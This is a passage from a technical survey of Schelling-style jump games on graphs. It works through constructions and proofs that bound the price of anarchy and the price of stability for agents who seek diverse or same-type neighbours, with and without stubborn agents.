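$$SW(v) \;\geq\; n - n_R + 1 \;\geq\; n - \max_T n_T + 1.$$

Each of the $n$ agents can get $k-1$ at best. Dividing that total by the minimum above caps the price of anarchy at

$$\frac{(k-1)\,n}{n + 1 - \max_T n_T}.$$

A game with 99 red agents and one blue shows how the worst case arises. The graph consists of a cluster of 100 mutually adjacent nodes and a line of 100 nodes, with one end of the line joined to a node in the cluster. If the agents fill the cluster, every agent has a neighbour of the other colour, so welfare is 100. If they fill the line, with the blue agent at the end away from the cluster, only the blue agent and the red next to it have such a neighbour, so welfare is 2. The line is still an equilibrium, because the only empty node next to an agent is the cluster node joined to the line. A red that moved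 there would get nothing, and the blue agent would get 1, which it already has. The ratio of the two welfares is 50, which matches the formula.

In general, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to the number of agents. If all types are the same size, it grows in proportion to the number of types, $k$, and never exceeds $k$. For 100 agents in four equal types, the formula gives 300/76, or about 3.95. For 100 agents in ten equal types, it gives 900/91, or about 9.89.

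This reverses the pattern for agents who want a large share of unlike neighbours, whose cap of $k/(k-1)$ falls towards 1 as the number of types $k$ grows. In both games, an agent who moves to an empty node beside a single agent of another type gets a utility of 1. That is the maximum when utility is a share, but it may be a small fraction of the maximum, $k-1$, when utility is a count of types.

The loss is smaller when each place has few neighbours. On lines and rings, an agent has at most two neighbours, so it can miss out on at most two types. For $k$ types of equal size, Narayanan and colleagues prove a price of anarchy of 4/3 when $k=2$ and $2k/(k-1)$ when $k \geq 3$. The latter is 3 for three types and falls towards 2 as types are added, because the one type that may get nothing becomes a smaller share of the population.

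When welfare is measured by the number of mixed edges, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to $n$ even when the types are equal, as the ring and the cluster illustrate. If the types are equal and every node has the same number of neighbours, $\delta$, the price of anarchy is of order $\delta$. It is at most $2\delta$, because there can be at most $n\delta/2$ mixed edges and every equilibrium has at least $n/4$.

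These results are far from determining the price of stability. For the four-type game with 100 reds, the formula gives an upper bound of 309/4, or about 77, while the true value is 1.47.

### Jumps that go round in a circle

The two constructions have equilibria, but it is unknown whether every variety-seeking game does. With three or more types, agents can keep making improving jumps forever. Narayanan and colleagues show this with nine agents, three each of red, blue and green, on two rings of six nodes. Each outer node has an edge to the inner node with the same number. The inner ring holds blue, green, red, blue, green and red, in that order. These agents never move, because each has both other types beside it on the ring and so gets 2, the maximum. The other three agents move around the outer ring.

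| Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Node 6 | Next jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | blue | green | – | – | – | red, 1 to 4 |
| – | blue | green | red | – | – | blue, 2 to 5 |
| – | – | green | red | blue | – | green, 3 to 6 |
| – | – | – | red | blue | green | red, 4 to 1 |
| red | – | – | – | blue | green | blue, 5 to 2 |
| red | blue | – | – | – | green | green, 6 to 3 |

At the start, the red agent at node 1 has two blue neighbours, one on each ring, and gets 1. At node 4 its neighbours would be a blue agent on the inner ring and the green agent at node 3, so it jumps there and gets 2. The blue agent at node 2 has now lost its only red neighbour, so it drops from 2 to 1 and makes the next jump, which does the same to the green agent. After six jumps the agents are back where they started.

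The agents can't follow any other sequence of jumps, because at every stage exactly one agent has less than 2 and only one empty node would give it more. Each jump adds 1 to the mover's utility and takes 1 from the agent it leaves behind, so welfare stays at 17 throughout. The same graph allows the highest possible welfare, 18. If the outer ring holds red, green and blue at nodes 1, 2 and 3, all nine agents get 2 and nobody wants to move. This assignment is the starting one with the blue and green agents swapped, but agents who jump alone to empty nodes can't make that swap from the starting assignment.

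Endless cycles of this kind rule out a potential function for the class as a whole, but there is one when only one node is empty, as in the two constructions with many reds. In that case, the number of types next to the empty node never rises. Suppose a red agent with $y$ other types around it improves its position by jumping to the empty node. That node must have had at least $y+1$ other types next to it. The node the agent leaves is now empty and has at most $y+1$ types next to it, the $y$ other types and possibly red. If the number stays the same, the agent had at least one red neighbour before the jump and has none after it, so the number of edges between agents of the same type falls. A sequence of improving jumps therefore cannot return to its starting point, and the agents must reach an equilibrium.

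In the four-type game, the blue agent's jump lowers the number of types beside the vacancy from two (green and yellow) to one (red). This count guarantees an equilibrium, but it falls even as the reds lose their blue neighbour. Because it has no fixed relation to welfare, it can't give an upper bound on the price of stability the way the potential function for shared network costs does.

Narayanan and colleagues find potential functions in two further cases: graphs in which no node has more than two neighbours, and graphs in which every node has exactly three neighbours and two nodes are empty. For some graphs with any number of empty nodes, they construct an equilibrium directly. An assignment is an equilibrium if every agent has a utility of at least 1 and no empty node is next to more than one type, because an agent that jumps then gets at most 1. They prove that every tree has an equilibrium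 by arranging the agents to meet this condition or a similar one. They also construct equilibria on all pairs of joined rings, including the one with the endless cycle. They do the same on grids that wrap around in both directions, provided there are at least nine rows and columns, three types and eight agents in the largest type. Most of these assignments guarantee an agent only one other type nearby, so the proofs don't show that a good stable assignment exists.

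Narayanan and colleagues conjecture that every game of this kind has an equilibrium and that a potential function always exists when exactly two nodes are empty. In preliminary experiments on random graphs, they found cycles only with three or more empty nodes, which supports the second conjecture.

The 2026 journal version adds a conjecture that the price of stability never exceeds some constant, however many agents or types there are. If the conjecture is true, the three-type variant shows that the constant is at least 2. Both that variant and the four-type game rely on one very large type and several types with a single member. For types of equal size, the price of stability is at most $k$, and neither game gives a lower bound above 1.

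## Agents who want neighbours of their own type

When agents want neighbours of their own type, the bounds on the price of stability are much closer together than when agents seek diversity. With two types of equal size and no stubborn agents, large games can lose about half of the optimal welfare, but not much more. With stubborn agents, the loss has no limit.

In the jump game of Elkind and colleagues, an agent's utility is the fraction of its neighbours who share its type, or 0 if it has no neighbours. An agent with one like and one unlike neighbour gets 1/2, and so does an agent with ten of each. Their utilities would differ if each agent also counted itself. Elkind and colleagues motivate the game with the example of Detroit, whose population was 83% African American in 2015, while neighbouring Oakland County's was 77% white. They attribute such patterns in rich countries mainly to where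 residents choose to live.

### Ten agents on a tree

Elkind and colleagues show that a gap can arise even without stubborn agents. Their example has five red and five blue agents on a tree of 11 nodes. Node x is joined to y1, α and y2. Three leaves hang from y1, three from y2, and one, β, from α. The table gives the colour and utility of the agent at each node in three assignments.

| Node | Optimal assignment | After a red agent jumps to x | Best equilibrium |
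|---|---|---|---|
| x | empty | red, 1/3 | red, 1/2 |
| y1 | red, 1 | red, 1 | red, 1 |
| three leaves of y1 | red, 1 each | red, 1 each | red, 1 each |
| α | blue, 1 | blue, 1/2 | empty |
| β | blue, 1 | blue, 1 | blue, 0 |
| y2 | blue, 2/3 | blue, 2/3 | blue, 3/4 |
| two leaves of y2 | blue, 1 each | blue, 1 each | blue, 1 each |
| third leaf of y2 | red, 0 | empty | blue, 1 |
| Welfare | 26/3 | 34/4 | 33/4 |

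Elkind and colleagues compare the last two columns. In the assignment worth 34/4, the blue agent at α has one neighbour of each colour and gets 1/2. It jumps to the empty leaf, whose only neighbour is the blue agent at y2, and gets 1. The agent at β then has no neighbours, so its utility drops from 1 to 0. The agents at x and y2 gain 1/6 and 1/12. The externality, which is the total change in the other agents' utility, is therefore -3/4. The mover gains 1/2, so welfare falls by 1/4. Since no equilibrium is worth more than 33/4, the price of stability is at least 34/33, or about 1.03.

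Elkind and colleagues, in the journal version, call the assignment with welfare 34/4 optimal, but the one in the first column has welfare 1/6 higher. The exact price of stability of this tree is therefore 104/99, or about 1.05. The published lower bound still holds, because any assignment with higher welfare than every equilibrium gives a valid lower bound.

The maximum welfare is 26/3. When a red and a blue agent are adjacent, each loses 1 divided by its number of neighbours. If x is empty, the tree splits into pieces of four, four and two nodes. No combination of whole pieces holds exactly five agents, so at least one piece must contain both colours. The loss is smallest when a four-node piece has one agent of the other colour, placed on a leaf. That agent loses 1 and the agent at the centre loses 1/3, for a total of 4/3. If any other node is empty, the agents lose at least 3/2 in total.

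The optimal assignment is unstable because that odd agent gains by jumping to x. Its only neighbour is blue, but at x one of its three neighbours would be red. The jump raises its utility by 1/3, lowers that of the agent at α by 1/2 and produces the assignment worth 34/4. Two jumps therefore lead from the optimum to the best equilibrium.

### Why the tree has only one equilibrium

The journal proof finds the equilibria by asking which node can be empty:

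- **x cannot be.** If y1, α and y2 all have the same colour, at least one of them has a leaf of the other colour and would get 1 at x. If two are red and one is blue, the other four blue agents can't all be on leaves next to the blue one. At least one has only a red neighbour, and it would get 1/3 at x.
- **y1 and y2 cannot be.** If y1 is empty, its three leaves have no neighbours. A leaf agent with the same colour as x gains by moving to y1. If all three have the other colour, any of them would get 2/3 there.
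- **A leaf cannot be.** Suppose the empty leaf belongs to y2 or α and the agent above it is red. Every other red agent could get 1 at the leaf, so none of them may have a blue neighbour. If y1 is red, x and the three leaves of y1 must then be red too, which makes six reds in all. If y1 is blue, those four must be blue. That uses up all the blue agents, so the remaining neighbour of x is a red agent with a blue neighbour, and it jumps. The same argument, with y1 and y2 exchanged, covers the leaves of y1.

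The only remaining case is that α is empty. The agents at x and β must then differ in colour, since otherwise the one at β would move to α and get 1. Any agent on a leaf of y1 or y2 could get 1/2 at α, so none of them can be getting 0, and each must have the same colour as the agent above it. This makes two groups of four, one red and one blue, which gives the equilibrium in the table or its mirror image. The assignment worth 97/12 that the 2019 conference paper lists as a further equilibrium is not one, because the agent at y2 would gain by jumping to β.

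### From 34/33 to 2

*Not all Strangers are the Same* (Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Voudouris, 2021) later raised the bound from 34/33 to almost 2, still with two types of equal size and no stubborn agents. The size of the construction depends on a number $b$, and with $b=10$ it has 4,620 agents of each colour on 9,241 nodes. The names in the table are descriptive labels for the groups of nodes.

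| Places | Number | Adjacent places | Good assignment | Only equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 2,205 | each other, one core leaf each, all bridges | red, 0.91 | red, 1 |
| Core leaves | 2,205 | one core place each | red, 1 | red, 1 |
| Bridges, 10 for each suburb | 210 | the whole core, their own suburb | blue, 0.09 (one empty) | red, 0.91 |
| Suburbs, 21 of 210 places | 4,410 | their own 10 bridges, the hub | blue, 1 | blue, 0.09 (one empty) |
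| Hub | 1 | all suburbs, all hub leaves | blue, 0.95 | blue, 1 |
| Hub leaves | 210 | the hub | red, 0 | blue, 1 |
| Welfare | | | 8,648 | 5,214 |

In the good assignment, the blue agents on the bridges have few blue neighbours, because each is next to the whole red core. But their presence there means that agents in the suburbs have only blue neighbours. The red agents on the hub leaves get 0, because their only neighbour is the blue agent on the hub.

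One of those red agents can get a utility of 0.91 by jumping to the empty bridge. A blue agent on another bridge can then jump to the hub leaf the red agent left and raise its utility from 0.09 to 1. If red and blue agents keep alternating such jumps, the reds take over all the bridges. A blue agent from a suburb then takes the last hub leaf, and the agents reach the equilibrium after 420 jumps. Almost every agent that moves gains about 0.9. But there are more than ten times as many agents in the suburbs as there are jumps, and the utility of nearly all of them falls from 1 to 1/11, because ten of their eleven neighbours are now red.

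Most of the proof that there is no other equilibrium, apart from symmetric versions of this one, consists of showing that the empty place must be in a suburb and that the hub and its leaves share a colour, say blue. The rest follows from comparing a few fractions:

1. A core agent has 2,415 neighbours, and the empty suburb place has 11. If the core contained both colours, neither colour would want to jump only if the red share were the same in both places. Since 2,415 and 11 have no common factor, that share would have to be 0 or 1, which is impossible with both colours in the core.
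2. The core and its leaves have 4,410 places and the hub and its leaves have 211. That is 4,621 in total, one more than the number of blue agents, so the core and its leaves must be red.
3. A blue agent on a bridge would get at most 210/2,415, or 0.087. The empty suburb place is next to the blue hub and offers at least 1/11, or 0.091. No blue agent therefore stays on a bridge.

The red agents exactly fill the 4,620 places in the core, its leaves and the bridges. The ratio of the two welfares is 1.66 for $b=10$. For $b=100$, with about 8.1 million agents, it is 1.96, and it tends to 2 as $b$ grows.

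### How much any equilibrium guarantees

An upper bound comes from the price of anarchy, by the same argument as for agents who want a large share of unlike neighbours. Suppose the graph is connected, no agent is stubborn and each of the $k$ types has $n/k$ agents, with at least two per type. Take an empty node with $s$ neighbours, $x_T$ of them of type $T$. An agent of type $T$ could get $x_T/s$ there, or $(x_T-1)/(s-1)$ if it is already one of the neighbours. In an equilibrium, the agents' utilities therefore add up to

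$$SW(v) \;\geq\; \sum_T \left(\frac{n}{k}-1\right)\frac{x_T}{s} \;=\; \frac{n}{k}-1.$$

The optimum is at most $n$, so the price of anarchy is at most $kn/(n-k)$, which is close to $k$ in large games.

Elkind and colleagues show that equilibria this bad exist. Their example for two types has two clusters, each with all its nodes adjacent to one another. If each colour has its own cluster, everyone gets 1. If each cluster is half red and half blue, nearly everyone gets 1/2, and no one would get more by moving to the only empty node, which has one red and one blue neighbour. In this example the optimal assignment is also stable, so the price of stability is 1.

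For two equal types, the upper bound is $2n/(n-2)$. This is 2.0004 for the 9,240 agents above, so the worst-case price of stability in large games is 2. The gap between the bounds is wider in smaller games. The upper bound is 4 for four agents and 2.5 for ten, while the tree with ten agents gives 1.05. The construction with the suburbs covers only two types, and for three or more equal types the upper bound of about $k$ has no matching lower bound.

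If the types differ in size, the price of anarchy grows in proportion to $n$. For example, on a star with eight red agents, two blue agents and one empty leaf, welfare is 7.78 with a red agent in the centre and 1.11 with a blue one there, and both assignments are stable. The price of stability in this example is again 1, but the only proven upper bound on the price of stability for unequal types in general is also of order $n$.

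Kanellopoulos and colleagues also study partly tolerant agents, who count a neighbour of another type as a fraction $t$ of a like neighbour, with $t$ between 0 and 1. With two types, an agent that has neighbours then gets $t+(1-t)u_i$, where $u_i$ is its old utility. It ranks places where it has neighbours as before, but the lowest utility it can get there is now $t$ instead of 0. The bound of 2 on the price of stability becomes $2/(1+t)$, so when $t=1/2$ the price of stability in the worst large games is 4/3.

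The gap disappears if agents care about the numbers of like and unlike neighbours instead of the fraction who are like them. Elkind and colleagues consider agents who gain a fixed nonnegative amount for each like neighbour and lose a fixed nonnegative amount for each unlike one. An edge is then worth the same to the agents at both ends, so the externality of a move equals the mover's gain. Welfare rises by twice that gain, and without stubborn agents the price of stability is 1. With fractions, an edge can be worth far more to the agent at one end than to the agent at the other. On the tree, the edge between α and β is worth 1 to the agent at β, who has no other neighbour, and only 1/2 to the agent at α.

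### Two free agents among stubborn ones

Elkind and colleagues' examples of stubborn agents are older people and homeowners who owe more on their mortgages than their homes are worth. Very small games can have very large gaps when they include such agents.

Two of their constructions have the same form. Two strategic blue agents choose among three free nodes, z1, z2 and z3, and stubborn agents occupy all the others. The only neighbour of z2 is z1, whose other neighbours are all stubborn red agents. All of z3's neighbours are stubborn, and some are blue. The best assignment puts the two strategic agents at z1 and z2. The agent at z2 then gets utility 1, but the one at z1 gets less than it would at z3, so it moves there.

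In the first game, z1 has one red neighbour, and z3 has $x+1$ blue neighbours and $x$ red ones. There are $x+1$ stubborn agents of each colour. When the strategic agents occupy the adjacent positions z1 and z2, they get 1/2 and 1 respectively, for a welfare of 3/2. The agent at z1 can move to z3 and get $(x+1)/(2x+1)$, which is slightly more than 1/2. This leaves the agent at z2 alone, so it gets 0.

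The resulting assignment is stable. The agent at z3 would get only 1/2 by returning to z1, and the agent at z2 would have no blue neighbour there. If the two agents are at z1 and z3 instead, the one at z3 jumps to z2 and gets 1, so that assignment is unstable. The price of stability is therefore

$$\frac{3/2}{(x+1)/(2x+1)} = \frac{3(2x+1)}{2(x+1)}.$$

This is 2.25 for $x=1$, 2.86 for $x=10$ and 2.99 for $x=100$, and tends to 3 as $x$ grows. With $x=10$, the agent that moves gains 1/42 and the other loses 1.

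### A gap with no finite limit

Lowering what an agent gets at both z1 and z3 can make the gap as large as one likes. Let $\varepsilon$ be a small number such that $1/\varepsilon$ is a whole number. Suppose z1 has enough red neighbours that an agent there gets $\varepsilon/2$ when the other is at z2, and z3 has one blue neighbour and enough red ones that an agent there gets $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 1/10$, this takes 19 red neighbours at z1, and nine red and one blue at z3. The two strategic agents are interchangeable, so there are only three ways to place them.

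| Occupied nodes | Utilities | Welfare | Next jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 and z2 | 0.05 and 1 | 1.05 | z1 to z3 |
| z2 and z3 | 0 and 0.1 | 0.1 | none |
| z1 and z3 | 0 and 0.1 | 0.1 | z3 to z2 |

The only equilibrium has a welfare of 0.1, so the price of stability is 10.5. The optimal assignment is not stable because one agent would gain 0.05 by leaving it, which would make the other agent lose 1. In general, the optimal welfare is $1+\varepsilon/2$ and the equilibrium welfare is $\varepsilon$, so the price of stability is $1/\varepsilon + 1/2$. With $\varepsilon = 1/100$ it is 100.5. The number of stubborn agents needed grows at the same rate as the price of stability, which is therefore roughly a third of the total number of agents.

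In this game there are 28 stubborn red agents and one stubborn blue agent. Elkind and colleagues state the bound of 3 separately, for games in which each type has the same number of stubborn agents. But the gap has no finite limit in those games either. Suppose we add 27 stubborn blue agents, each next to one stubborn red agent and nobody else, so that there are 28 of each colour. The three free nodes have the same neighbours as before, and stubborn agents don't count towards welfare, so the price of stability is still 10.5. The same addition works for any $\varepsilon$. This argument is not in the paper.

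### What stubborn agents change

In each of these games, one agent has to accept a slightly worse place so that another can have a very good one. The agent at z2 gets all of its utility from a single neighbour, and so does the agent at β on the tree. The games differ in how bad the equilibrium can become after that neighbour leaves.

The shares that the different types would get at an empty node always add up to 1. If every type has the same number of strategic agents, a node that is unattractive to one type is attractive to another, and if the members of that other type don't jump there, they must already be doing well. This keeps welfare above $n/k-1$ when nobody is stubborn. In the game with $\varepsilon = 1/10$, the empty node z1 is next to 19 reds and one blue in the equilibrium. A strategic red agent would get at least 0.95 there, but all the red agents are stubborn. Only the two blue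 agents can move, and they would get at most 0.05 at z1.

The welfare loss is again bounded if the types have equal numbers of strategic agents and equal numbers of stubborn ones. Elkind and colleagues prove that if each type has $t \geq 2$ strategic agents, every equilibrium on a connected graph has a welfare of at least $t-1$. The optimum is at most $kt$, so the price of anarchy is at most $kt/(t-1)$, and the price of stability can't exceed that. For two types, the bound is 4 when $t=2$ and 2.2 when $t=11$.

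### Trees without an equilibrium

For the tree without an equilibrium that Elkind and colleagues found, the price of stability is undefined. Like the tree with the 34/33 gap, it has 11 nodes and five strategic agents of each colour, but its edges are different. An end node and three branch nodes are joined to a central node, and each branch node has two leaves. Whichever node is empty, some agent wants to move:

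- **The end node.** Suppose the central agent is red. The other four reds can't exactly fill branches of three nodes each, so some branch has a red agent beside a blue one. That red agent would get 1 at the end node.
- **The central node.** Suppose the agent at the end node is red. It has no neighbours, so it moves to the centre if any branch node is red. If all three are blue, the other reds are on leaves with only a blue neighbour, and each of them gains by moving to the centre.
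- **A branch node.** Its two leaves have no neighbours. If their agents have the same colour, either one gains by moving to the branch node. If not, one of them matches the central agent and gains by moving next to it.
- **A leaf.** Suppose the agent above it is red. Any other red agent with a blue neighbour would get 1 at the leaf. If there were none, the eight nodes on the far side of the branch node would all have to be the same colour, and there are only five agents of each.

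Kanellopoulos and colleagues extend this result to partly tolerant agents, for every $t$ below 1. Stars, paths and rings always have an equilibrium. Elkind and colleagues show that, on general graphs, deciding whether an equilibrium exists and finding the optimal assignment are both NP-hard.

### Boards like Schelling's

Kanellopoulos and colleagues prove that an equilibrium always exists for two types of equal size on a rectangular grid where each square has up to four neighbours. They fill the grid column by column, placing the red agents first, then the empty squares, then the blue agents. If there are at least as many empty squares as squares in a column, no red agent is next to a blue one. Every agent then gets 1, so the price of stability is 1.

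If there are fewer empty squares, some agents touch the other colour, and counting them gives a bound on the price of stability that the paper does not state. Suppose each column has $m$ squares, where $m$ is at most the number of columns, and $e$ squares on the board are empty. Then $m-e$ red agents each have one blue neighbour, and $m-e$ blue agents each have one red neighbour. Each of these $2(m-e)$ agents gets at least 1/2, so the total loss is at most $m-e$. With 98 agents on a board of 10 by 10, welfare is at least 90 and the price of stability is at most 1.09. As square boards grow, the bound tends to 1, because the border between the colours grows more slowly than the population.

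These stable assignments are almost completely segregated, and segregation raises welfare as defined here. Elkind and colleagues therefore also count the agents who have at least one neighbour of another type. On a path of five nodes with two red and two blue agents, the only equilibrium leaves the middle node empty, with the reds on one side and the blues on the other. Every agent has utility 1, so no welfare is lost. But no agent has a neighbour of the other colour, and all four would if each side held one red and one blue agent. The price of stability measured by this count is therefore unbounded in this game, even though the best assignment for welfare is stable.

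## When agents prefer many friends to few

Under the ordinary same-type fraction, a red agent with one red neighbour and no others gets a utility of 1, and so does a red agent with ten. Kanellopoulos, Kyropoulou and Voudouris (2020), in *Modified Schelling Games*, find it more realistic that the agent would prefer the larger group. They therefore count the agent itself as part of its neighbourhood. If agent $i$ has $x_i(v)$ neighbours, of whom $s_i(v)$ are friends, meaning agents of its own type, its utility is

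$$u_i(v) = \frac{s_i(v)}{x_i(v)+1}.$$

An agent whose neighbours are all friends now gets 1/2 with one friend, 2/3 with two and 10/11 with ten. The extra 1 in the denominator mainly affects agents with few neighbours. An agent with 500 friends among 1,000 neighbours gets 0.4995 instead of 0.5.

### One type is enough for a game

If all agents are of the same type, one neighbour is as good as many under the ordinary fraction, so agents don't compete for nodes with more neighbours. Under the modified utility, an agent with $x$ neighbours gets $x/(x+1)$, so it jumps whenever an empty node would give it more neighbours.

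These games always have an equilibrium. Let $E$ be the number of edges with an agent at both ends. An agent that leaves three neighbours for five removes three such edges and creates five. $E$ therefore rises with every improving jump, which makes it a potential function. It can't exceed $n(n-1)/2$, so the agents reach an equilibrium after at most that many jumps. The 2020 paper defines its potential as a sum over all nodes, which doesn't work, because an agent can gain neighbours by moving to a node with fewer edges. *Network Allocation Games with Anonymous Preferences* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2026) sums over occupied nodes only, which gives $2E$, and shows that this potential works for any utility that rises with the number of neighbours, even if the agents have different utility functions. The potential fails if some agents want neighbours and others don't. On a path of five nodes,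 an agent who wants a neighbour and another who wants none never settle, because one keeps approaching and the other keeps leaving.

If utility were the number of neighbours, welfare would equal $2E$ and the optimal assignment would be stable. But with $x/(x+1)$, each further neighbour adds less utility than the last. The second adds 1/6, while the tenth adds only 1/110. A jump can therefore raise $E$ and still lower welfare if it takes neighbours from agents who have few and gives them to agents who have many.

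### A chain that comes apart from the end

Kanellopoulos and colleagues use this effect to show that the price of stability can be at least 15/14, or about 1.07. Their game has $3\lambda+10$ agents of one type, where $\lambda$ is the number of layers in a chain. The place names in the table are descriptive labels.

| Places | Number | Adjacent places | Utility in the chain layout | Utility in the only equilibrium |
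|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 6 | each other, all connectors | 9/10 | 9/10 |
| Connectors | 4 | the whole core, the whole annex | 6/7 | $(3\lambda+6)/(3\lambda+7)$ |
| Annex | $3\lambda$ | all connectors | empty | 4/5 |
| Chain, $\lambda$ layers of 3 | $3\lambda$ | all places in the layers before and after | 6/7, but 3/4 in the two end layers | empty |

A single edge between the annex and the first layer keeps the graph connected.

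An agent in the middle of the chain has six neighbours and no reason to leave, but an agent in the last layer has only three. A place in the annex is next to the four connectors, so the agent jumps there and gains 4/5 − 3/4 = 1/20. The three agents it leaves behind lose 1/42 each and the four connectors gain 1/56 each. These changes cancel out, so the first jump raises welfare by 1/20. After all three agents in the last layer have left, welfare is the same as at the start.

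The next layer is now the end of the chain, so its agents have three neighbours instead of six. They leave too, and the remaining layers follow one by one. The connectors gain less and less from each new neighbour, and soon their gains no longer make up for the losses. Over a long chain, the loss is close to 6/35 per layer, because three agents each drop from 6/7 to 4/5.

With 100 layers, the potential $E$ rises from 930 to 1,239 while welfare falls from 265.3 to 249.4. Each edge in the chain joins two agents with at most six neighbours each, whereas each edge in the annex has a connector at one end, which ends up with 306 neighbours.

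The agents can't stop moving until the chain is empty. Suppose some agents are still in the chain. The chain has only $3\lambda$ places, so at least ten agents are outside it, and at least one place outside it is empty. If all four connector places are occupied, any empty place in the core or annex is next to at least four agents. If a connector place is empty, at most three of those ten agents are on connector places, so at least seven are in the core and annex, all next to the empty place. In both cases, an agent at the end of the chain has at most three neighbours and can get more by moving to an empty place outside the chain.

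| Layers | Agents | Welfare of the chain layout | Welfare of the equilibrium | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 33.9 | 33.3 | 1.018 |
| 100 | 310 | 265.3 | 249.4 | 1.064 |
| 1,000 | 3,010 | 2,579.6 | 2,409.4 | 1.071 |

The ratio tends to 15/14. The chain layout is not quite optimal, since the first jump improves it, but the lower bound still holds.

### Moving the worst-off agent first

For one type, Kanellopoulos and colleagues also prove that the price of stability is at most 3/2, which improves on the bound of about 2 that follows from the price of anarchy. On a connected graph, an agent with no neighbours can jump next to somebody, so every agent in an equilibrium has a neighbour and gets at least 1/2. No agent can get more than $(n-1)/n$, so the optimum is at most $n-1$ and the price of anarchy is at most $2-2/n$. Some games reach this value, such as one with 100 agents on a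 path that ends in a cluster of 100 mutually adjacent nodes. If the agents sit in separate pairs along the path, with two empty nodes between consecutive pairs, nobody can get more than one neighbour by moving. Welfare is then 50, but it would be 99 if the agents filled the cluster.

The bound falls to 3/2 if there is an equilibrium in which all but two agents have at least two neighbours, and so get at least 2/3. The proof starts from an optimal assignment and always has the worst-off agent move first. If several agents are tied for worst off, one that can gain by moving goes first.

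1. **Some agent in the optimum has only one neighbour.** The optimum is then stable. Suppose instead that somebody could gain by jumping to an empty node. If that agent has two or more neighbours, the node must offer it at least three. An agent with one neighbour would then find at least two there, so it could gain too. In any case, then, some agent with one neighbour can gain at least 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. If the neighbour it leaves had $y \geq 2$ neighbours, that neighbour loses at most $1/(y(y+1))$, which is no more than 1/6. The agents around the new place gain, so welfare would rise, which is impossible at an optimum. The published proof omits the case $y=1$, in which the two agents form a separate pair. There the abandoned partner can also jump next to somebody and get at least 1/2 again, so welfare would still rise.

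2. **Every agent in the optimum has at least two neighbours.** If the worst-off agent has three or more, so does everyone else, and its old neighbours still have at least two after it jumps. If it has exactly two, each of them may be left with one. At most two agents then have a single neighbour.

3. **One or two agents have a single neighbour, and they are not adjacent to each other.** If one of them can gain, it jumps to a place with at least two neighbours. The agent it leaves had at least two neighbours and may now have one, so it may take the mover's place among the worst off. Their number does not grow.

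4. **Two agents have only each other.** If one can gain by jumping, the other may be left alone. It moves next, to a place with at least one neighbour, and nobody loses by its departure. At most one agent then has a single neighbour.

Because $E$ rises with every jump, the process must end, and it ends at an equilibrium where at most two agents get 1/2 and all others get at least 2/3. Its welfare is at least $\frac{2}{3}(n-2)+1$, so

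$$PoS \;\leq\; \frac{n-1}{\frac{2}{3}(n-2)+1} \;=\; \frac{3(n-1)}{2n-1} \;<\; \frac{3}{2}.$$

The bound is probably loose, because the optimum is worth $n-1$ only if all the agents are adjacent to one another, and then no agent wants to leave. The worst case for one type lies between 15/14 and 3/2.

Kanellopoulos and colleagues described this as the first non-trivial upper bound on the price of stability for Schelling games on general graphs. Others have followed, but for different games. Kanellopoulos and colleagues' later bound of 2, for two equal types under the ordinary fraction, is the price of anarchy. In *Tolerance is Necessary for Stability*, Bilò, Bilò and colleagues (2022) consider agents who swap places and like a certain mix of colours best. They measure welfare by the number of agents with a neighbour of the other colour, not by total utility. By that measure, the price of stability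 is 2 on bipartite graphs if agents prefer an even mix, but it can grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ on general graphs. *Schelling Games with Continuous Types* (2023) gives bounds of order $n$ for games in which types are numbers and agents are worse off near types far from their own. None of these results narrows the interval for one type.

### Two types and 31 connecting places

With two types of equal size, the price of stability can be at least 4/3. Kanellopoulos and colleagues prove this with $y$ red and $y$ blue agents on a graph with three groups of nodes:

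- $C$ is a clique of $y-\alpha+1$ nodes, all adjacent to one another.
- $I$ has $\alpha$ nodes, where $\alpha$ is an odd number smaller than $y$. Each has an edge to every node in $C$ and $J$, but none to the rest of $I$.
- $J$ has $y$ nodes, whose only neighbours are in $I$.

One node is always empty. The table shows two assignments for $y=1000$ and $\alpha=31$, with the utility that each agent gets.

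| Group | Nodes | Better layout | An equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ | 970 | 970 red, 0.968 | 970 red, 0.983 |
| $I$ | 31 | 31 blue, 0.492 | 15 red, 0.500; 16 blue, 0.499 |
| $J$ | 1,000 | 969 blue, 0.969; 30 red, 0 | 984 blue, 0.500; 15 red, 0.469 |
| Welfare | | 1,893 | 1,468 |

The 31 agents in $I$ are the only neighbours of everyone in $J$. If they are all blue, the blue agents in $J$ get nearly 1. The reds in $C$ lose little, because each still has 969 red neighbours. The agents in $I$ have almost equal numbers of red and blue neighbours, so they get only about half.

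A blue agent in $I$ can raise its utility from 0.492 to 0.968 by jumping to the empty node in $J$, where all its neighbours are blue. This raises welfare by 0.4. A red agent in $J$, whose utility is 0, then jumps to the vacated node in $I$ and gets 0.507. This second jump lowers the utility of each of the 970 blue agents now in $J$ by 0.03, and welfare falls by about 28. After 15 such pairs of jumps, the agents reach the equilibrium in the table.

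Other equilibria may do better, but in all of them the two colours share $I$ almost evenly. To see why, suppose the reds had at least three more places in $I$ than the blues. Then somebody would want to move, wherever the empty node is:

- **In $J$:** A red agent in $I$ gets less than 1/2 and would get more than 1/2 at the empty node.
- **In $I$:** A blue agent in $J$ gets less than 1/2 and would get at least 1/2 at the empty node.
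- **In $C$:** If $C$ has at least as many reds as blues, a red agent in $I$ gets less than 1/2 and would get more than 1/2 in $C$. If $C$ has more blues, a blue agent in $J$ gains by moving there.

The same holds with the colours exchanged, so the numbers of red and blue agents in $I$ differ by at most two. With 31 places, neither colour can have more than 16. An agent in $J$ then has at most 16 friends among at least 30 neighbours and gets at most 16/31. The agents in $J$ together get at most 517, and those in $C$ and $I$ add less than 1,000. In general,

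$$SW(v) \;\leq\; y\left(1+\frac{\alpha+1}{2\alpha}\right).$$

For the optimum, Kanellopoulos and colleagues use a lower bound that leaves out some small terms of the better layout:

$$SW(v^*) \;\geq\; (y-\alpha)\left(\frac{y-\alpha}{y+1}+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+1}\right).$$

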